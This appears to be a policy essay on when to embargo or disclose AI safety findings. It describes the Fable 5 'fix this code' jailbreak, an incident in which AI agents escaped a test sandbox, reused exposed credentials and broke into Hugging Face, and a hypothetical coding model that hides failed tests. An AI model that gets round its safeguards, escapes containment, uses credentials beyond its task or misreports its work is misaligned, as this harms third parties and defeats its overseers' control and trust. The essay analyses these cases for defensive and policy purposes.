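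Governments may also want to use the flaw themselves. Anthropic quotes the US government's position that disclosing a newly found vulnerability serves the national interest "in the vast majority of cases", but not necessarily all. Jailbreaks are probably less useful to US agencies, which can ask a developer for a model without the safeguards, than to foreign governments that can't.

The remaining worry is that officials will overreact. A senior official who hears about a flaw over the phone usually can't judge how serious it is, and may get more blame for ignoring a real danger than for acting on a false alarm.

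### Who told whom about Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for cyber defenders. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) has more from unnamed officials, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the company's version from that evening. Times are Eastern.

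| When | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June | Anthropic told the government several times about the planned release, and the government didn't object | A source close to Anthropic, in Axios |
| 9 to 11 June | Amazon researchers found the jailbreak, and Amazon told Anthropic | Herrera and Nolan |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it on a White House call about something else, then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Two sources familiar with Amazon, in Herrera and Nolan |
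| 11 June, evening, to 12 June, morning | Amazon shared its report with officials, and at least five other companies called officials too | Sources in Axios |
| 12 June, early | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model | An official, in Axios |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, in Axios |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The export control order arrived | Anthropic |
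| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lost access | Axios |
| 26 June | The government let Mythos 5 return to some US organisations | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 | Anthropic |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. The official described hours of talks on Friday morning, but a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came with no earlier sign that the government saw a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the people who called that morning asked for a withdrawal without explaining why. Anthropic said that evening that it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no specifics. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* links the 90-minute deadline to the letter instead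 of the earlier call. The earlier time is more likely, because Axios got it directly from a source and The Decoder was summarising Axios.

Amazon's part is also unclear. Its spokesperson said only that governments often "seek our counsel" on security risks, which suggests officials had asked. But according to the two sources familiar with Amazon, Jassy raised the issue himself, and officials then sent him to Bessent. He also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the model shut down. Herrera and Nolan couldn't establish whether Jassy expected that result.

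Nobody has published the date Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon did so promptly, while Kahn (2026), writing three days before them in *‘Fix this code’*, found the timing unclear. If the researchers began testing when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had two days at most before the government heard. There was no agreed date and no agreed view of how serious the finding was. The names of the five other companies aren't public either, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies had found anything themselves or were repeating Amazon's finding.

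Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get approval before letting any foreign nationals use either model, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and some of its own staff are foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", because the powers behind it weren't designed for software used over the internet.

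The shutdown also made it impossible to keep the technique private. Anthropic had to explain to hundreds of millions of customers why the model had disappeared, and its statement that evening described the jailbreak as asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Disclosing this did no harm in Fable 5's case because the model was offline. But a government that acts openly on a confidential report will usually end the embargo, because the vendor has to tell its customers what happened.

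### Did the government overreact?

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Anthropic chose her, but she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

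By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to "review the code for security issues", but when asked to "fix this code", it wrote patches. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing those patches, which took several manual steps. The model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

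Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work, not a jailbreak. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Moussouris, her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report when they signed, so the letter is better evidence of how much they valued the models than of how dangerous the technique was.

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do the same things. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in the report. At least eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit that was demonstrated. If these results are right, an attacker who used the jailbreak exactly as Amazon did would have gained nothing.

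But the results mainly show that Amazon's examples were easy. A serious attacker would paste in a program whose flaws nobody knew about. The important question was whether "fix this code" would then get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a model of its class could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, and its classifiers are also supposed to block searches for very complex flaws. But Anthropic describes no test on unknown flaws. Amazon could have settled this by including some harder examples.

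The government's case is harder to assess because it has said little in public. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't reach the level of Mythos. That is a reason to worry about the model, but it doesn't show that this jailbreak unlocked its dangerous capabilities. Another source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the finding as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access. This complaint has some merit, since Anthropic blocked the technique once it had to.

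Officials also had other reasons to be angry with Anthropic. The company had fought with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. It had also given Mythos to about 50 more organisations than the government had approved, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms firm, had ties to China. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may therefore have prompted the order without being the main reason for it. This makes the Fable 5 case weaker evidence against early notice than it first appears, because a government on better terms with the company might have just asked for a fix. Still, a finder has to deal with the current government, whatever its relations with the company.

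Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's figure of over 99% of cases blocked is right, she was wrong about the first point. She was apparently right about the second, because the new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, so a programmer still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the fix was worth it.

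The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that another part had just treated as a threat to the country. Lutnick was more reserved, crediting the negotiations with "significant progress" in a letter about the partial release on 26 June, quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

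On the public evidence, a 19-day worldwide shutdown was far too much for what Amazon had shown. A pause of a day or two would have been easier to defend, because a provider can switch a hosted model back on, but nobody can undo a successful attack. The government does not seem to have run a technical check first, since neither the press reconstructions nor Anthropic's account mentions a government laboratory trying the jailbreak before the order went out. The technique was simple enough that such a check might have taken an afternoon.

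### A scale for jailbreaks

Much of the argument in June was about how serious the jailbreak was, and the two sides had no common way to measure that. Anthropic then began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon and other companies. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way of rating software flaws.

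The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If the answer is not at all, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.
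- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Assessors may raise the resulting level if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic's sample ratings include CJS-4 for a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, and CJS-0 for help with a database attack that common tutorials already explain.

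One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high, because the attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of systems. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

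This is a sensible way to decide whether blocking one model would reduce the danger. It would also have made the disagreement over Fable 5 much clearer, because both sides would at least have known which experiment to run. In Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique gave no capability gain, so it would be rated CJS-0 however easy it was to use. If the government had evidence that the technique also found flaws that other models couldn't find, the rating could have been much higher.

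### Can vendors settle how urgent a report is?

The scale has two features that could mislead someone deciding how fast to act. The first is that a dangerous ability stops counting once enough models have it, so a low score can mean either that the danger is small or that it is already widespread. If eight models can help break into a bank, a jailbreak that gets a ninth to do so may rate CJS-0, although a finance ministry would badly want to know about all nine. Jassy's broader warning to Bessent was of this kind.

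The other problem is how discoverability is scored. A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. This is a reasonable description of the current risk, but it means a finder who reports quietly may get a lower rating, and a slower response, than one who posts the prompt online. The score could also rise suddenly if the jailbreak leaks. A developer should probably schedule the fix by the score the jailbreak would have after a leak, since the embargo exists to give the developer time to finish before one happens.

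0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes another scale, from 0 to 10, on which a jailbreak scores higher the more vendors and models it affects. This breadth accounts for up to 4 of the 10 points. A jailbreak that works on one vendor out of five and one model out of ten would get only 0.65 points for breadth. This scale suits a coordinator who has to decide how many companies to call. The CJS scale is better for judging how much an attacker gains, so a coordinator who has to do both needs both scores.

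A bigger difficulty is that the developer will in practice produce most of the evidence used to score capability gain, because it has the model, the logs and the staff to compare the model with its rivals. It also has the most to lose from a high score. When Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from it. Anthropic was judging its own product when it told SecurityWeek that his post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, though that may well be correct.

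The draft has some protection against this. Assessors can't argue a score down once they have calculated it, and Amazon, whose report started the dispute, is helping to write the rules. But the individual scores still depend on judgement, and all the named partners are large technology companies. The scale also covers only cyberattacks, so it wouldn't help with a biology jailbreak.

A vendor-led scale can define the question in dispute, but when the vendor and the reporter disagree on the answer, someone else has to run the tests. CAISI could do this in the United States, and the AI Security Institute could in Britain. Anthropic has promised to give government partners early access to its most capable models and to share new safeguards with them for independent testing, so CAISI should have what it needs.

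### What the law requires

Reports to governments have so far depended largely on phone calls and goodwill. Three sets of official rules now cover reporting security flaws to governments, but lawmakers and officials wrote all three with software in mind. The table compares them with the promise Anthropic made when it got Fable 5 back.

| Route | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Jailbreaks? |
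|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clearing house | AI companies and infrastructure operators that choose to | Software vulnerabilities | None in the order | Not mentioned |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | Vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and severe security incidents | First warning within 24 hours | Rarely |
| China's 2021 rule | Providers of network products in China | Any security vulnerability in their products | 2 days | Unclear |
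| Anthropic's pledge | Anthropic | "Significant" jailbreaks and patterns of misuse | None | Yes |

President Trump ordered the creation of the American clearing house on 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5 came out. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury, working with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, to set up a voluntary body that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, confirms them, and helps get patches written and distributed. The body, called Gold Eagle, opened in July, and the White House (2026) said it had already begun taking in vulnerabilities.

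A bug that Fable 5 finds in a bank's software would belong there. A way of getting Fable 5 to look for the bug probably wouldn't, unless Gold Eagle's staff read "software vulnerabilities" broadly. Another part of the order sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to powerful AI models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. That could catch a jailbreak before release, but the arrangement creates no channel for reporting one found afterwards. The same part disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate power, to much the same effect.

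Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that the announcement left open how companies would join and how the government would protect sensitive reports. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris wrote that the US government and most private organisations "still lack critical process basics". The NSA's involvement also raises the long-standing question of whether it would use reported flaws for offence, since the agency spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones. The order sets no deadline for Gold Eagle to pass a flaw to the vendor or let anyone publish it.

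The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Both go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally forwards the notice to its counterparts in other affected countries, but it can delay this for security reasons, including when a coordinated disclosure is under way.

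Few jailbreaks would meet the Act's conditions. The Act covers products, and a model used only through a website is usually a service, although the servers behind a downloadable app can count as part of the product. The duty also starts only when there is reliable evidence of malicious exploitation, and a report from Amazon's researchers isn't such evidence. A jailbreak for biological weapons is even less likely to qualify, because the Act is about the security of computers and networks. On this reading, Anthropic wouldn't have had to report the Fable 5 jailbreak even if the duty had already been in force.

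The EU's trigger limits the risk of early notice, because telling a government about a flaw that attackers already have gives away much less. China's rule has no such limit. Since September 2021, providers of network products have had to tell the industry ministry about any vulnerability within two days of learning of it, whether or not a patch exists. The state therefore learns about many flaws while they can still be exploited. The rule also forbids anyone from giving unpublished vulnerability details to foreign organisations other than the product's provider.

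In an early case, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the Log4Shell flaw and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the affected software, as coordinated disclosure requires. Chinese media reported that China's industry ministry then suspended a cooperation agreement with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well.

The Chinese rule doesn't mention jailbreaks, and it is uncertain whether officials would treat one as a vulnerability in a network product. If they did, the rule would hinder the sharing needed for transferable jailbreaks. A researcher in China who found a jailbreak that worked on both Kimi and Claude could tell each developer about its own model, but she might break the rule if she told Anthropic that Kimi was vulnerable too.

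Anthropic's pledge is the only one of the four that clearly covers jailbreaks, and it binds only Anthropic. The company decides what counts as significant and hasn't tied the pledge to a level on its own scale. It could easily do so, for example by promising to tell CAISI about anything rated CJS-3 or above within a day of confirming it.

### Choosing the moment

None of these rules clearly obliges the independent researcher with the universal jailbreak to tell a government. Her jailbreak helps with biological weapons, so she has a good reason to send it to CAISI or the AI Security Institute on the same day as the companies. Their staff can reproduce it, press a company that doesn't answer, and tell ministers how serious it is before anyone else does. Someone who finds a jailbreak as narrow as Amazon's should usually give the developer a few weeks first, and go to the government sooner only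 if attackers are using it or the developer doesn't respond. In both cases, the finder should try the same requests on a few weaker models and include the results, since that comparison was what Anthropic and the government most needed on 12 June.

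## Does an embargo suit AI safety findings that are not jailbreaks?

A developer can try to block a jailbreak, but with other AI safety findings there may be nobody who can fix the problem. These findings might show that a model can do something dangerous, that it deceives its users, or that a safety test gives wrong results. Sometimes an AI system has caused harm before anyone notices the problem. Whether delaying publication helps still depends on the same five conditions: someone can fix the problem, the fix takes a bounded time, it reaches the people exposed, the finding stays secret until then, and publishing it afterwards helps defenders more than attackers.

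The strongest case for an embargo on such a finding comes from biology.

### Toxins that passed the DNA screen

Biologists who want to make a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company. The company's screening software compares each order with known toxins and viruses. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, tested whether AI could help dangerous orders get past this software.

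Horvitz and Wittmann used freely available protein design tools. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines the protein's shape and therefore what it does. Given a shape, the tools can propose new chains that should fold into it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning. Horvitz and Wittmann generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin. Two synthesis companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to run the versions through their screening, and almost all of them passed.

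At a workshop that month, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told Horvitz that he probably shouldn't distribute the paper, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The team shared it with a few trusted contacts, including some in government. Jake Beal, who develops screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, helped decide who else could safely hear about it. The group reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours might as well join, since keeping the secret from them would achieve little. Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's security staff, and the team copied the way emergency response teams handle software flaws.

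Beal's software had failed because it looked for long stretches that matched a toxin, and the AI tools had changed the sequence too much for any to remain. But the tools had preserved the structurally important parts, so the software could look for those instead. Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two.

Those early results covered only ricin, so the team tested the patches more broadly by rewriting 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports a total of roughly 76,000 designs. The confidential work lasted 10 months, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Around July 2024, the team described the flaw to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members, and told it where to get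 the updated software.

Schneier writes in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* that, before the patches, two of the four screening tools in the study did fairly well, one had mixed results and one let most of the variants through. Their makers updated three of the four. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool had flagged only about 23% of the variants and that average detection after the patches was 72%. Science News reports that the patched tools missed only about 3%. The tools generally ignored the many variants whose predicted shape was so unlike the original that they would be unlikely to work. The 72% probably includes those variants, while the 3% covers the ones most likely to be dangerous.

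The proteins were never made, so we don't know how many would have been toxic. The study measured whether software could recognise suspicious designs. Its results are enough to justify a patch but provide little evidence of how close anyone was to making a weapon.

### What came out, and what stayed restricted

The case clearly meets the first two conditions. The team could list the people who had to change their software, and the first changes took days or weeks. It meets the third less well because, as Ticong notes, some DNA sellers don't screen orders, so a software patch doesn't affect them. The finding apparently stayed secret, although the design tools were free and anyone with the right skills could have repeated the experiment. James Diggans of Twist told Science News that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, so the danger during those ten months was probably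 small.

The fifth condition holds for only part of the finding. Synthesis companies and governments needed to know that AI could defeat the screening. The rewritten sequences would mostly have saved an attacker some work.

In December 2024, the team released a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, that left out much of the detail. *Science* rejected the first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz told *The Tech* that replication by bad actors was "the exact same thing we're trying to avoid".

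They decided to restrict access to three kinds of material: the rewritten sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software caught, and the code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, decides who gets them. Applicants say who they are, where they work and what they want the data for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign usage agreements that include non-disclosure terms, while rejected applicants get the reasons and can reply. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently, and the rules allow material to be declassified once the risk has fallen.

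So the finding had an embargo, and the most sensitive material has an indefinite restriction that is openly described as one. This is better than calling both an embargo and never ending it. The weakness is that IBBIS controls access and its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, co-wrote the paper, so a scientist who suspects the paper is wrong has to ask a co-author's organisation for the data. The committee and the written reasons help, but an appeal to someone outside IBBIS would be more convincing.

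The timing is harder to defend. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) appeared in Science 706 days after Microsoft's first technical report on the subject. Wittmann said the team had spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish and how. Some of that time overlapped with the work on patches, but the industry had the fix about 15 months before the Science paper came out. The preprint ended most of the secrecy five months after the fix. It could probably have come sooner, since it left out the parts people were still arguing about.

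### Dangerous capabilities

The team could fix the problem through DNA screening because a would-be poisoner still has to turn a design into physical DNA, and most companies that make DNA already screened orders. Nobody patched the AI tools that designed the toxins. They were open source, and the ability to rewrite ricin also helps design medicines. Wittmann similarly argued that safeguards in this field should mostly sit in the surrounding system, not in the model.

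When a model has a dangerous capability, the person who can fix the problem may have nothing to do with AI. If a model can find flaws in banking software, the bank's suppliers can patch them, so the finder can set a sensible end date for an embargo. But nobody can write a patch to stop a model from imitating anyone's voice over the phone, so the finder of that capability has no fix to wait for.

An unreleased hosted model is a special case because the developer controls who can use it. The developer can keep the capability private while it builds safeguards, and the release gives the delay a natural end. But the developer may spend months preparing for an ability that a competitor's model will soon have too, while hospitals, banks and governments don't know that they should prepare.

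This table applies the conditions to all four kinds of finding. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Finding | Who can fix what | How soon | Who is harmed by silence | What attackers gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability | The developer can limit access; others may control a checkpoint | Weeks if there is a checkpoint, otherwise unknown | People who need to prepare defences | Possibly a lot, if the method comes out too |
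| Deception or unwanted aims | The developer can retrain the model; users can supervise it more closely | Unknown for retraining, at once for supervision | Users, other developers and regulators | Very little |
| A fault in an evaluation | The test's maintainer can correct it; its users can rerun it | Days to weeks | Everyone who relies on the scores | Little, unless the test is there to stop attackers |
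| An incident | The operator can stop the system; victims can lock it out | Hours to days | Victims, and others with the same weakness | Something, until victims close the hole |

A fix for a capability can also go out of date. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* whether an attacker could get past the patched software by ordering a toxin's DNA in pieces. They cut 5,505 suspicious sequences into about 700,000 fragments. Two of the four tools reliably caught fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (DNA letters), and newer versions of the other two improved. An earlier laboratory study with harmless proteins also suggested that current design tools may not be able to redesign a protein so that it gets past the patched software and still works.

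But all four screening tools still depend on some resemblance to a natural sequence. If design tools become able to make working proteins that share less than about 30% of their sequence with anything natural, this kind of screening will stop working, and nobody has a replacement ready.

Wittmann and colleagues published that warning anyway and restricted only the data. Waiting for a fix would have meant an embargo with no end date. Attackers can't do much with a warning that screening will fail against tools that don't exist yet, but the people who write screening software now know what they need to build. The decision to publish this unpatchable flaw seems right, as does the same group's decision to keep a patchable one private for ten months.

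### Models that deceive

Suppose a company finds that its coding model sometimes hides failed tests and tells users that everything passed. Attackers can't do much with this information, because the model already misleads people without their help. But users who know about the problem can rerun the tests themselves, or keep the model away from jobs where nobody checks its work.

An embargo would therefore keep the information from the people who need it while protecting them from almost no one. It would also have no obvious end date. The company could retrain the model to stop lying, but the training might only teach it to lie in ways that are harder to detect, and finding out which had happened could take longer than the retraining.

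There are still two decent arguments for some delay. One is that the finding may be wrong. Researchers often look for deception by putting a model in an invented situation, and odd behaviour there may not carry over to ordinary use. A few weeks' notice is justified because the developer has logs and older versions of the model, so it can often check this better than an outsider.

The other argument for an embargo is that a published test may end up in the training data of later models, since developers train them on text from the internet. A model that recognises the test might then behave well only while taking it. This is a good reason to keep the exact scenarios private, perhaps for years, but the researchers can still publish what they found and roughly how they looked for it.

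Anthropic and OpenAI handled findings of this kind in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own in-house safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of the safeguards around their models for the tests, and they published their results in parallel on 27 August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for made-up facts.

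Each company kept its unflattering findings about the other's product private for a time, and then they were published without either company having to fix anything first. Because each could be embarrassed by the other's findings, neither had much to gain from stalling. An outside researcher who tests a company's model has no such leverage.

The delay still made the results less current. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August, and the tests didn't cover it. Some of the results customers read three weeks later were therefore about models OpenAI had already superseded. A few weeks is short for a software embargo, but a new model can come out in that time.

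### Tests that give wrong results

A fault in an evaluation is usually easy to fix and harmful to hide. Suppose five developers use the same test to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards, and a scoring error marks some dangerous answers as harmless. The maintainer can correct the error in a day. If each developer releases a model every 90 days, about five models will be released after being checked with the faulty test during a 90-day embargo, compared with an expected 0.4 during a one-week embargo. Attackers learn nothing useful from the correction, except perhaps which existing models to examine more closely.

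The maintainer may want that week to make sure the fault is real and to rerun the most important results. A longer delay seems unlikely to achieve more.

This reasoning fails for DNA screening software. The software is also a test that others rely on, and in 2023 it was giving wrong results. But it is meant to stop people who want to cheat it, and publishing how it fails would help them. An embargo on a finding about a faulty test therefore makes sense mostly when the test is meant to stop such people, rather than only to measure something.

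### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills internally, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline based on a conference talk by OpenAI, which the table combines with later accounts.

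| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first reached the internet, through a package server called Artifactory | A team inside OpenAI |
| 26 June | Agents exploited an unknown flaw to run commands on the server | Apparently nobody |
| 4 July | The agents' activity crashed the server; OpenAI patched the flaw and reported it | OpenAI and whoever received its report |
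| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, but not who was responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, without the culprit's name |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public, in outline |
| 5 August | OpenAI presented a timeline at the Black Hat security conference | The public, in more detail |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report | The public |

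Both companies disclosed the attack quickly. Hugging Face went public three days after the intrusion ended, and OpenAI did so a day after it worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI realized this when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that the agents had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because someone had used them in an attack.

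OpenAI also lists other organisations whose exposed credentials the agents had used. Those organisations needed private warnings before the details were published, and a delay of days or weeks to warn them is reasonable. Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first announcement that it was "sharing preliminary findings at this stage to help defenders". The full report followed 36 days later.

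The silence before the attack is much harder to justify. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had noticed by 26 May that the models had reached the internet. The public heard nothing about it for 56 days. The silence had no planned end date, and quite possibly nobody had thought of the discovery as something to disclose. OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Its agents had also started finding Hugging Face credentials around the time of the discovery, although the company thinks this was unrelated to the later breach. Privately warning Hugging Face in May would have been a very small burden for OpenAI.

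The incident produced two kinds of finding. The flaws in Artifactory were ordinary software vulnerabilities that the vendor could patch, so a standard embargo suited them. The other finding was that OpenAI's agents looked for ways out of their test environment and helped one another use them. Patching the software didn't stop this behavior. After OpenAI closed the flaw behind the July outage, the agents got out through a separate, previously unknown flaw. If other developers who test agents had heard about the behavior in May or June, they could have checked their own systems, even without knowing how the flaws worked.

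The test environment also had flaws that could distort its scores. Willison's timeline describes one agent that was accidentally given an impossible task and another whose task lacked a key file. The second agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had the file, and others began reading and writing messages there. A model that can read notes from earlier models may look more capable than it is on its own. Anyone who relied on scores from that environment needed to know about this flaw, and disclosing it would have taught attackers nothing.

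The Frontier Model Forum had published advice on such cases two weeks before the agents reached the internet. The advice distinguishes incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority after something serious, from information sharing, which is continuous and voluntary. The Forum thinks near misses and early warning signs should usually be handled through information sharing, because rules that require a report of every anomaly would make the serious ones hard to find. By that reasoning, OpenAI should have shared the discovery of 26 May with the other five members, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

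The Forum also warns that tight deadlines can produce premature and unreliable reports if they are set on the assumption that a company already knows the cause. This is a fair concern about a full technical report, which took OpenAI more than a month, but a weak argument against a short first notice, which OpenAI published within a day and labelled preliminary.

The gap was longer in a second case from 2026. An AI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not receive a report until 10 September, at least 72 days later. How serious the delay was depends on when the agent's operator learned of the access. If the operator discovered it in September while going through old logs, it reported the access quickly, though it had been slow to notice. If the operator knew in June, it left a government unable to check its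 own system for more than two months. Closing off the agent's access would explain a delay of a few days at most.

### What waiting costs science

While a finding is private, the developer goes on making decisions, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment, point out mistakes or act on the result. On 11 June, 16 days after its team had noticed agents reaching the internet, OpenAI began training a new experimental model to be highly persistent. The model had access to the same server and to the messages that earlier models had left there. Metz and Stone report that an unreleased model trained for persistence, apparently this one, carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Outside experts might not have changed OpenAI's decision in June, but they had no chance to ask whether it was wise to make agents more persistent before stopping them from escaping.

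Partial disclosure causes a different problem, because outsiders can't verify a company's account of its own incident. OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented" and said it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It was admitting a failure, but also describing its own product in flattering terms. Two days later, Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported calls for more transparency. Outsiders couldn't answer the question in his headline because OpenAI had most of the evidence.

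Alexanian said that people working on responsible protein design found the DNA project's paper much more convincing than several others they had read on AI and biological risk, because it had numbers. The other papers contained little data, often because the researchers feared helping attackers. If researchers keep withholding their evidence, skeptical readers will have no reason to change their minds, and some real warnings will sound like speculation.

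Publishing early can also do harm, because outsiders can misread an early result, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed. A few weeks of checking can prevent that kind of mistake. Delays harm science mainly when they continue after the checking is done.

### Making a delay less costly

Announcing early that a finding exists, and when the details will follow, can reduce the drawbacks of an embargo. Project Zero does this for software flaws, and OpenAI's announcement of 21 July and the DNA preprint both worked roughly this way. The approach suits capabilities and incidents well, because the people at risk can start preparing without knowing the method. But nobody can check a vague notice. A company could gain publicity by announcing that its model is frighteningly capable and then never publish the evidence, so the notice needs to include a date for publishing it.

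Another option is to let independent reviewers see the evidence during the embargo. Peer reviewers at Science played part of this role in the DNA case. They asked for sensitive details that the team had withheld, so the team had to find a safe way to share them.

Independent review is much better than the developer's word alone, but a few reviewers can't replace a whole field. Reviewers also need the right to publish their disagreements without the developer's approval; otherwise they are closer to consultants than independent reviewers. During a long embargo, they should be able to object publicly if the developer is about to make a decision that the finding affects, such as releasing the model. They could do that without revealing technical details.

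The third way is to set a publication date that doesn't depend on a fix. This matters most for deception and for capabilities without a checkpoint, where nobody can say when a fix will arrive. Suppose OpenAI had a rule to publish an outline 30 days after confirming that agents had escaped a test environment. The outline would have been due on 25 June, 16 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. It might not have prevented the attack, but Hugging Face would have had a reason to look for exposed credentials, and OpenAI's own managers would have had to read about the problem.

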